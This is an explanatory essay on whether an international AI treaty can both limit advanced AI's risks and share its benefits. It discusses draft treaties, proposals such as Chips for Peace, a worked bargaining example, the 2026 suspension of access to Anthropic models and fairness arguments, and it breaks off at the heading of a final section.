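# Whether an AI treaty can distribute the benefits of advanced AI as well as reduce its risks

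## What an AI treaty is and what there is to share

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states on the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence. No treaty in force limits how powerful a system a country or company may build, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several that would. Most drafts aim to prevent catastrophes, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon or humans losing control of a system. Some also promise that the gains from AI, including new medicines, better public services and profits, will reach the countries that don't build it, which is nearly every country. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading general-purpose models, which makes these two the main "frontier AI states". People disagree about whether one agreement can both reduce the danger and spread the gains, and whether it should.

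### Signing, ratifying and leaving

Governments often announce cooperation on AI without binding themselves, usually in a declaration. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a guide to the vocabulary of international law, states often choose that word deliberately to show that they do not intend to create binding obligations. In November 2026 the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes as a commitment to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure behind AI. Its title alone suggests that no court could enforce it. The same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made an even less formal agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury Secretary described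 it on television, but no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A treaty takes more steps. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each government then seeks approval at home. Signing usually does not bind a state to the treaty. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, treats signature as a sign of willingness to continue the process, though the signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, or through "acceptance" or "approval", which have the same legal effect according to WIPO's *Treaty Terminology Glossary*. Even then, the treaty has no force until enough states have done so.

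A treaty can take years to bind the states that sign it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. It had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the European Union ratified it on 15 May, according to a separate notice (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force roughly three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed no ratification by either when it listed Albania's signature of June 2026.

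States can also leave treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state that left an AI treaty under a similar clause would no longer be bound by its limits, but would keep the benefits it had already received, including money, training for its engineers and downloaded models. It would lose only continuing benefits, such as paid-for use of a model over the internet.

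Many states may never join an AI treaty, even if they would gain from other states' restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a collective action problem in which common safety standards may leave all states better off, but each state has reason to ignore them. Countries with small AI sectors also worry that the rules will hold back an industry they hoped to build.

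Stricter agreements that resemble arms control also raise fears that rivals will cheat secretly and that inspections will expose state secrets, according to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, builds a proposal around the fear of cheating, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Ho and colleagues see some room for hope because training a leading model takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it. They also warn that talks on verification are always fraught and often fail, as they did for biological weapons.

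Some governments object to an AI treaty on principle. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Offering shared benefits would not address that objection, since the United States would be the one providing them.

### Clauses that limit and clauses that give

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the full text of a short draft treaty, article by article, with clauses for both reducing AI's risks and sharing its benefits. It borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

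Its Article II bans any system developed with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This total measures compute, the processing power that goes into a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^25, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Article II also prohibits AI at or above human level, for civilian or military use. Article V requires states to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, and to accept checks that nobody is using the reported sites to break the cap.

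The benefit clause, Article VII, is a single sentence. Each state "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It names no sum, recipient or date. An inspector could in principle show that a state had broken Article II, but it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking Article VII. (The draft is soft elsewhere too: visits by independent evaluators and the enforcement agency itself also rest on promises to negotiate.)

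Benefit clauses can be specific. A treaty could oblige frontier states to license their companies' models to members at a fixed price (an access clause) or to pay a set share of AI tax revenue into a fund (a transfer clause). It could also found a joint laboratory with agreed contributions and voting rights. Drafters have mostly not been this specific, and any such clause would have to be compatible with the treaty's limits on AI. In Miotti's scheme, the cap stays until an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI safely, so the most valuable systems would not exist to share until then.

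### What there is to share, and why anyone would

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts that widen or speed up other countries' access to the economic or social gains from AI. They group what countries could share by stage of production. The first group is the resources used to develop a model, which are compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to the finished system through an application, an API (a connection that lets outsiders use the model while its owner keeps it and can cut them off) or open weights (trained parameters released for anyone to download). The third is financial proceeds from the system, such as a portion of profits or tax revenue, or dividends from shares in AI companies.

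Each of these is less useful without the others. Chips do little for a country without engineers to use them, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection.

The GovAI report finds three motives behind calls to share the benefits of AI. One is growth. By default, the gains may stay in rich countries and, within countries, go to the owners of capital rather than workers. Automation also threatens poorer economies, because many of them compete on labour-intensive work that machines could come to do more cheaply. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues argue that AI revenue could help to change that if it is directed to them.

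Technological self-determination is a different aim. It is a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. A country could have cheap access to excellent foreign models and still lack this capacity, because the supplier could demand concessions, as states that control oil do. Some kinds of sharing would deepen the country's dependence. A recipient that plans around promised benefits is more vulnerable if the giver withdraws them, and a giver might insist that the recipient build no competing models or use only the giver's cloud services.

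Geopolitical reasons for sharing mostly serve the giver. Frontier states might share to gain allies and markets, or because another country's safety protects their own. The United States, for example, already gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit. Frontier states might also share to make losing an AI race less frightening, so that countries that are behind feel less pressure to cut corners, or to reward countries that adopt safety standards. These last two reasons matter most for a treaty, because much of the other sharing could happen without one. A company can lower its prices in poor countries and a government can raise its aid budget whenever it likes.

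No form of sharing serves all three motives equally well. In a summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge that shared resources do most for self-determination but could spread dual-use technology, which has both civilian and harmful uses. Access to finished systems may be easier to arrange, though it needs controls against misuse. Money gives recipients the most choice but may give them no role in how AI develops.

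The motives also conflict. A frontier state may share benefits only to gain influence over recipients, which anyone who cares about self-determination would see as a defect. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* criticizes US-led schemes on this ground, arguing that they might get results soon but risk concentrating power further in Washington and Beijing, while countries outside the rich world gain little autonomy.

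### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly where it was, from power sharing, which shifts it. The United States would be sharing benefits if it let an ally use its best models under monitoring, through an API that it could switch off. Giving another government control rights over those models would be power sharing, because the United States could no longer decide alone what they do.

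The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, as Justen admits. Giving enough money irrevocably starts to look like sharing power. Sharing the same model can count as either, because access to the strongest systems counts as power sharing only when it is unmonitored.

The distinction matters because sharing access and sharing control may secure different concessions. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China would have to consider that the United States might later break its word, keep sole control of the technology and leave China with little in return. Revocable access to a chatbot would not remove that worry. Shared control might, although Justen concedes that every promise weakens if one state gets so far ahead that it could break any agreement with few consequences.

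### How the two aims came together

Benefit sharing entered AI debates as a principle with no legal mechanism behind it. In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, produced 23 principles for AI. The Shared Benefit principle reads, in full: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to it. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, took it as a claim, made before anyone knows who will hold the technology, that it does not belong to whoever develops it first. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE wanted it to add that the benefit should not depend on wealth. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that a rule about benefiting as many people as possible can excuse serious harm to a few. The principle does not name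 anyone who must share the benefits, so nobody in the discussion could identify who owed them.

In 2018 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, put "broadly distributed benefits" first among the principles in its charter, as Dennis and colleagues note. That was one company's promise, and a company can rewrite its own charter. More recently, OpenAI has emphasized limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published late in 2026, proposes two principles for common standards among developers, neither of which concerns distribution. The first is evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the second is proof of sufficient safeguards before progress past each capability threshold.

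Some proposals addressed to states in 2023 combined sharing AI's benefits with reducing its risks. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined four international bodies. A commission would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to underserved countries, much as Gavi does with vaccines. A safety project would pool researchers and computing power.

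Ho and colleagues also matched each task to the goals it serves, and found little overlap between the tasks that share benefits and those that reduce risks. Distributing access clearly helps to spread beneficial technology, but only "maybe" helps to make AI safe or to ease rivalry between states. Monitoring compliance helps to ease rivalry but not to spread technology. The link between sharing benefits and reducing risks is an idea they label speculative, that countries might get membership of the Collaborative, and its safe technology, on condition that they accept regulation.

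An open letter of the same year called on governments to ratify an international treaty that would reduce catastrophic risks "and ensure the benefits of AI for all". It listed four core components: a worldwide ceiling on training compute that falls over time, a joint safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, access to safe models through APIs, and a commission to check compliance. Only the API component would give anyone the use of AI, and the letter justified it as a way to weaken the incentive to race, so the treaty would share benefits largely to protect its limits.

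Two years later, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported a new appeal by more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and AI experts. They called for agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" to limit AI's risks.

### Whether one treaty can do both, and whether it should

Whether one treaty can both distribute AI's benefits and reduce its risks depends on whether states that would refuse limits offered alone would accept them as part of a package, a tactic negotiators call issue linkage. It also depends on whether frontier states would keep sharing benefits after signing. Even if such a treaty would work, whether it is desirable would still depend on its side effects and fairness. Dennis and colleagues list five problems with benefit sharing. Two bear mainly on feasibility: too many parties may have to act against their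 own interests, and rivalry may stop leading states from sharing anything strategic. The other three bear on whether sharing is wise: markets might spread the gains anyway, wider access might increase the danger, and providers might use the benefits to coerce recipients.

People have answered these questions in four main ways:

- Those who see benefits as the price of restraint hold that states will accept limits only as part of a grand bargain, in which they get help with the safe uses of AI in return.
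- Those who argue from fairness hold that people everywhere have a claim on AI's gains whatever their governments sign, a concern that Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, express in the warning that current development risks excluding billions.
- Those who want a treaty confined to risk hold that it should limit or ban dangerous systems and leave distribution to other agreements.
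- Those who favour shared ownership or joint development hold that states should own or build the most advanced AI together, so that control and gains are in the same hands.

Individual proposals do not always fit one camp. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition, the central demand of the risk-only position, but the treaty Miotti drafted three years earlier included a benefit clause.

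## The case for benefits as the price of restraint

Limits on AI weigh most heavily on the states that are behind. A ceiling on training compute would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, but American companies would keep the models, chips and customers they already have. A country that hoped to catch up would have to give up the attempt. That loss could last. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, so the first countries to develop it may take an outsized share of the gains and make catching up harder for everyone else.

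States that are behind in AI can also undermine an agreement by staying out, cheating, or loosening their own rules to attract developers who dislike the rules elsewhere. O'Keefe thinks governments will be tempted to loosen their rules this way. If enough do, the leading states will have less reason to hold back.

If a government expects more from a promised share of another country's gains than from its own attempt to reach the frontier, which would probably fail, it has a selfish reason to accept limits. This argument doesn't require anyone to care about poverty or fairness. The benefits are offered in exchange for restraint, so they have to be large and believable enough to change the government's mind.

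### What the proposals would pay for

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would coordinate export controls and security rules to keep high-risk systems and the hardware for them away from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for what they give up by regulating, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

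The export controls make the plan enforceable. By O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. Members therefore get a reward for joining and face a penalty for leaving, so it isn't obvious how much of their restraint would come from the reward.

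O'Keefe insists that the reward be generous. Members could offer subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash. He says recipients should be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to offer, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He leaves open whether China could join. If China builds its own chip industry despite the export controls, he expects its absence to seriously weaken Chips for Peace.

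In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen adopts O'Keefe's coalition as one use for shared benefits and adds a second, protecting the American lead. An American project with no rival close behind could slow down for safety work. To keep that lead, Washington might give a competitor narrow AI tools for defence in exchange for credible promises to stop some high-risk development and not to steal model weights. It might also give Taiwan money and protection in exchange for secure chip supplies and tougher export controls. In this version the recipients stop while the United States carries on, so the world is safer only if the Americans spend the extra time on safety. Justen acknowledges that the US-led project might build new models faster than its safety solutions can keep up.

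He sorts what the United States could offer into four overlapping groups. The first is money and physical resources, such as aid, electricity grids or disaster insurance. The second is access to frontier AI, which Washington could limit by offering a model one to three generations behind the best, a narrow model for healthcare, or a strong model at reduced speed. The third is a say in important decisions. The fourth is national security, which covers protection in a war as well as defences against missiles and bioweapons. The list has to be this wide because some governments will care little about cheap software but a great deal about missile defence.

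These benefits may not satisfy a state that gives up a serious AI programme, so a treaty may also need to offer power sharing. Justen's examples of power sharing are access to model weights, access to offensive military technology and a veto over key decisions about frontier AI. Without credible power sharing, he warns, China might even see a reason to attack American data centres before the United States gained a decisive advantage.

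Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related exchange in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a lead in powerful AI and try to keep chips from its adversaries. It would then offer AI's benefits to a widening group of countries in return for their support. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the strategy, reports that it is gaining followers in national security, AI safety and technology in the US and allied countries. He says Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, call it the "entente". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later described his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already addressed AI's risks. The coalition offer fits that description, because it would reward countries for backing the democratic side without capping what the coalition itself builds.

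Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found three incentives that might attract signatories. States could pool money and talent in a joint research project. Leading states could distribute AI resources and technology to states that are not at the frontier. Or members could restrict trade in AI products with any state that fails to meet the agreed standards, an idea from Trager and colleagues. Scholefield, Martin and Barten consider benefit sharing and trade restrictions the most promising. In support of trade restrictions, they cite a finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

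The same review recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which public safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, and states would have to pause development of any model whose risks the institutes found unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty would need both the United States and China, yet its provisions cover audits, reporting by cloud companies and inspections, with no sharing of benefits. The review mentions that the treaty may also need incentives but does not specify how large they should be. O'Keefe comes closer to including benefits in the agreement itself, although he concedes that "we are far from understanding" what an attractive and just scheme would look like.

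### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth 100. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning and must spend 10 to compete. Racing is worth 10 to the laggard (20% of 100, minus 10), and the leader expects 80. The leader offers the laggard a share of the prize, *s*, to stay out of the race.

The laggard may doubt that the leader will deliver the promised share, *s*. If it puts the probability of delivery at *q*, staying out is worth 100 × *q* × *s* to it, and it accepts the deal when this exceeds 10. A leader that intends to deliver keeps 100 × (1 − *s*) and prefers the deal when this exceeds 80, so *s* has to be below 20%.

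If the laggard trusts the leader completely, any share between 10% and 20% makes both better off, because they divide the 10 that the laggard no longer spends on racing. If the laggard puts the chance of payment, *q*, at 80%, the share must exceed 12.5%. At 50%, it must exceed 20%, which is more than the leader will give. A deal is therefore possible only if *q* is above one half.

Offering a larger share doesn't solve this problem. A leader that doesn't intend to deliver would promise any share, so a very generous promise might make the laggard more suspicious.

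The example leaves out catastrophe, which is strange for an argument about safety, and it holds the laggard's strength constant. The table changes one assumption at a time. In the second row, the deal removes the danger of the race entirely.

| Assumption | Value of racing to the laggard | Lowest share it accepts with full trust | Highest share the leader pays | Trust needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
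| Original example | 10 | 10% | 20% | above 50% |
| A race has a 10% chance of destroying the prize | 8 | 8% | 28% | above 29% |
| The laggard has a 30% chance of winning | 20 | 20% | 30% | above 67% |
| Chip controls cut the laggard's chance to 15% | 5 | 5% | 15% | above 33% |

A deal is much easier to reach when the race is dangerous and both states believe it is. It is harder when the laggard is strong, because the laggard gives up more while the joint saving stays the same. That is discouraging, since a close rival's restraint matters most. Justen also warns that paying for restraint might lead states to speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. In the example, a laggard that raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30% doubles its minimum price.

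The example also leaves out other problems. The two states divide the prize like money, but a government that fears domination by the winner may not regard 15% of the proceeds as compensation. The laggard might take its share and race in secret. The gains could also go to private companies rather than the leader's government, and Justen admits that Washington would then have little more to offer than higher tax revenue. And if cheap AI products would reach the laggard anyway, only benefits beyond those would compensate it for restraint.

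### When access disappears

There are good reasons to think *q* would be low. The laggard has to stop now, while the leader only has to keep its promise later, after it has won. By then the laggard may have no programme left to restart, and no court can force the leader to comply. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot easily convince others that it will keep a promise once the promise no longer suits it.

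Rich countries' record on aid gives reason to doubt that they would share AI's gains. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded that target in 2023. A serious promise to share AI's gains could cost far more, and some of the money might go to a recent rival.

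Access to AI models can end faster than aid. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. The directive did not include specific details of the national security concern behind it.

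The restriction was an export control. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used its national security controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it in a letter of 30 June, telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. He also mentioned "deemed" exports. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

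Anthropic said it would begin restoring general access on 1 July. A few days before, the government had allowed a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) says that the decision came after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

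The June order did not break a promise, because the people who lost access were customers and the order did not suspend a treaty. The government cited security, perhaps with good reason, and made no exception for allies. A recipient state can lose its benefits because the leader cheats or because the leader is genuinely afraid, and *q* has to cover both.

The suspension also hurt the United States by shutting American customers out of the same models, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, tells companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Companies with such controls could cut off only foreign users, so the next suspension could do less harm to the United States.

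### Making the promise believable

Supporters of a bargain could propose that the leader pay in advance, which is the simplest way to reduce how much the laggard has to take on trust. If the leader hands over 12 before anyone has won, the laggard has more than the 10 it expected from racing, whether or not it trusts the leader. But once the laggard has the 12, racing is still worth 10 to it, so it has as much reason to race as before, and the leader now has to trust the laggard. Advance payment works if the laggard also gives up something equally hard to recover, such as its advanced chips.

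The form of the benefits matters because a state that defects keeps what it has already received. O'Keefe gives compute and model weights as examples of assets that the state could then use to undermine the limits the benefits were meant to secure. Cash is less dangerous, though a state can spend it on chips.

An escrow arrangement would protect both sides. Under this arrangement, which Justen offers as a speculative idea, states deposit valuable resources with a neutral third party. They get the resources back if they keep their word and lose them, possibly to the competitor, if they defect. Suppose the leader promises the laggard 15 and deposits 15. If the leader breaks its promise, the laggard collects the deposit, and the leader gains nothing by cheating.

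A deposit held by a third party might work for modest sums. But the leader would have to fund it from what it owns before it gains the benefits of advanced AI, and a share of an economy transformed by AI could be worth more than any government can set aside. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as default, such as whether the June order would have been a breach or a justified emergency measure if a treaty had promised access to Fable 5. And the third party would need to keep the deposit out of reach of the most powerful state in the world.

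Giving other countries shares in AI companies removes some of the need for governments to keep deciding to share the benefits. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund through which a group of governments would buy such shares and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's value, and so its payments, would rise with the companies' value, and no parliament would have to approve the money each year. A leading country that wanted to stop sharing would have to freeze or seize property, which is harder to do quietly than cutting an aid budget. However, the companies are subject to that country's law, and they can choose not to pay dividends. Shares also give no claim on the military benefits the leading country gets from AI.

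Hardware on the recipient's soil is harder to take back than access over the internet. Anthropic could disable its models within hours because it controlled the service, but the US government can't retrieve chips from a building in Riyadh by sending a letter. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommends more data centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the American lead in compute. Those safeguards weaken the recipient's guarantee. If the leader can monitor the chips and shut them off remotely, the recipient is almost as exposed to being cut off as a customer with an API. If it can't, the arrangement starts to become power sharing, and a recipient that defects keeps the hardware. Chips also age, and a data centre without new models loses value every year.

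Staged exchange is meant to limit what each side risks to one step at a time. Justen suggests that China could halt some frontier work without dismantling its programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. The threat to restart works only if racing remains worthwhile for China. If American companies keep improving their models while the Chinese programme stands idle, China's chance of winning shrinks with each step. In the worked example, racing is worth nothing to the laggard once its chance falls to 10%, and from then on the leader can stop providing benefits without consequence.

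A staged deal also needs a limit on the leader, which is a further reason to put benefits and restraint in one treaty. Justen fears a lead so large that a state could break its promises with little consequence, and mere belief in such a lead might stop others from making any deal. A cap that binds both the United States and China would make such a lead less likely and the promise to share benefits easier to believe. Amodei's coalition and Justen's plan to secure the American lead lack this protection because both let the leader keep advancing. However, a leader under a cap would have fewer benefits to share.

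### When the payment becomes a threat

Even if the leader reliably delivers the promised benefits, recipients that come to depend on its models are vulnerable to demands unrelated to AI safety. Dennis and colleagues also describe a more cynical tactic. A frontier state could restrict trade in technology that other countries could otherwise have bought on ordinary markets, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly preserves its own advantage.

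The last row of the table shows why a leader would be tempted to use chip controls. Controls that cut the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 15% also halve the value of racing to the laggard, and so halve the benefits it must be offered in return for restraint. The laggard signs willingly with or without the controls, but with them it accepts less because the leader has made its alternative worse.

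The US government has already written rules that could serve this purpose. In its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which covered the sale of the most powerful AI chips and the storage of advanced model weights in every country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the rule split the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The Trump administration signalled that it would replace the rule with something simpler before it took effect. An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2024) article calls the general approach of keeping cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies a "strategy of control". A government following this strategy could offer other countries admission to the club in return for concessions, and describe the arrangement as benefit sharing.

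The objection is strongest against O'Keefe's proposed export controls, which would deny non-members chips and data centres until they complied. He anticipates part of it by calling for the likely recipients to be well represented from the beginning and suggesting procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of more powerful members. A defender could add that pressure is sometimes legitimate. If a reckless laboratory in one country could start a pandemic everywhere, other states have a fair reason to withhold chips from that country, but they would not in a dispute over fishing rights or a United Nations vote.

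A treaty could write that difference down. Members would lose benefits only for breaking the safety limits, and a body other than the giver would decide whether they had. The same clause would make the original promise more credible, since the leader couldn't invent an excuse to withhold the benefits. But the United States seems very unlikely to agree without an exception for emergencies, and a leader could stretch that exception to cover an order like the one of June 2026, whose letter did not explain the concern behind it.

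Even a perfectly enforced bargain would favour countries with something to withhold. A state with no chance of building frontier AI has no frontier development to give up, so the leader in the worked example has no reason to pay it for restraint. It may still be able to offer a site for data centres or a promise not to shelter developers avoiding regulation elsewhere, and O'Keefe's coalition would pay for that kind of cooperation. But this argument gives no reason to share benefits with a country that can neither threaten the agreement nor help it, however poor that country is.

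## The case for access as a matter of fairness

People who argue from fairness say that citizens of countries with nothing to offer in a bargain still have a claim to a share of AI's gains. They think a treaty that ignored this claim would be unjust even if every member obeyed it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend this view in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Their "Central Claim" is that advanced technologies "belong to the world", meaning that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use". To benefit materially is to receive goods or services that a person can use, so permission to buy a subscription doesn't benefit someone without electricity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably also have a right to a say in how AI develops, but the Central Claim doesn't include it. On their view, inventors may earn more than everyone else but aren't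 entitled to keep all the gains.

The paper opens with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it royalty-free. The seat belt is an easy case because sharing it endangers nobody. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that spreading knowledge of dual-use technology may be unsafe, and suggest that developers could then meet the claim to access by providing tools or services instead. Their position is compatible with a treaty that bans some systems and keeps the weights of others secret.

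### Bearing the risk without the gains

Someone who has never used a computer could die in a pandemic caused by a pathogen that a stranger designed with an AI model. AI developers and their customers run the same risk, but they at least benefit from the technology. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024), a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that it is probably "a moral and political imperative" that all of humanity benefits, because the worst risks fall on everyone equally.

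A fair payment for risk is hard to determine. If AI development gave each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe, and $1,000 each were fair compensation, the total would be $8 trillion. Economists often infer the price of a risk from how much money people would accept to take it, but someone living on $3 a day would accept far less than a banker, so the poorest people would be paid least. A flat payment avoids this by treating every life as worth the same.

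The argument that people deserve a share of AI's benefits because they bear its risks supports limits on dangerous AI more directly than it supports sharing. People killed by a catastrophe can't be compensated, and many people would refuse the risk at any price. Similarly, a factory's neighbours want it to stop poisoning the river before they want damages. This is awkward for a treaty with both aims, because the better the limits work, the less risk people bear and the weaker this claim to the benefits becomes. If the limits removed the danger entirely, people would have a claim only for the risk they had already borne.

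### Compensation for countries that stop

A government that takes a farmer's field to build a road normally pays him, even if he has no power to stop the road. By a similar argument, India would be owed compensation under a treaty that lets the United States and China keep their best models but forbids India to train anything as large. Everyone would gain from the added safety, but India would give up its chance to catch up. In the worked example, chip controls reduced the payment needed to win the laggard's agreement, but on the fairness view, a leader that had deliberately weakened India's prospects would owe it more.

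However, a cap need not keep countries in their current positions. The ceiling in Miotti's draft treaty applies to the leaders too, and countries below it could keep improving until they reached it. The gap between countries' best models would narrow, though the leaders would keep their other advantages. Export controls hold other countries back more directly, because the states that impose them continue developing AI. Restricted countries therefore have the strongest claim to compensation for export controls and for limits that exempt existing models.

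The claim also belongs mostly to countries that were trying to catch up. France could ask for more than Malawi, which has no frontier programme to abandon. Malawi might lose something else if a cap delayed, for example, a malaria vaccine that a larger model would have found. But nobody could put a figure on that loss, and the larger model might also have caused a catastrophe.

How much a country loses depends on how the limits end. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a 2025 proposal would make a globally monitored development project a condition for lifting them. A state that had stopped its own programme and had no place in that project would be no closer to the frontier when the limits ended.

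Some people fear an outcome worse than a cap, in which the United States or China builds superintelligence, keeps control of it and stops every other country from following, by force if necessary, while offering modest funding and technology to those that cooperate. Unlike nuclear non-proliferation, which restricts a means of destruction, this monopoly could restrict the means of invention, perhaps permanently. Compensation wouldn't solve this, because a country living on payments still couldn't develop on its own terms. The fear is a better argument for prohibiting superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement and public support. It also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, which many researchers doubt.

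### Rules that a few countries write

Artigas and Manyika (2024) report that only seven countries took part in all of a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the United Nations, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the people who decide which models to build as a "small and unrepresentative group" in rich countries that lacks the legitimacy to decide for the world.

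This complaint is a stronger argument for giving countries a vote than for paying them, because frontier states could send money to every household and still decide alone which systems to build. A vote would not guarantee a share of the benefits, though, since an assembly of all countries might choose to share very little. GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI* explores ways to expand both participation in decisions and access to benefits while addressing frontier states' security and commercial concerns.

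A country without a vote on AI safety rules may also lose access to AI. It can't object if others write rules that classify the cheap open models its companies use as too dangerous. Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij, writing for Tech Policy Press, expect that neglecting a more global approach will shut the "Global Majority", the countries where most people live, out of the benefits in the short term and out of governance in the long term. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first of the international AI summits held in the Global South. According to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), it put the concerns of those countries at the core of its discussions. Hosting a summit can help a country shape the agenda, but it doesn't give the country a vote on binding rules.

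Urgency is the usual justification for starting with a small group of countries, and sometimes it is a good one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a core group could adopt safety rules first, though the rules should eventually bind every country. They also want a globally representative process to make all decisions about global-scale risks. These aims conflict, because countries that joined later would be accepting rules that others wrote. A ban on systems that could kill everyone may be legitimate without every country's consent. But that danger doesn't determine who may run the permitted systems or who receives what they produce, and countries excluded from those decisions have a strong complaint.

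### Gains large enough to share

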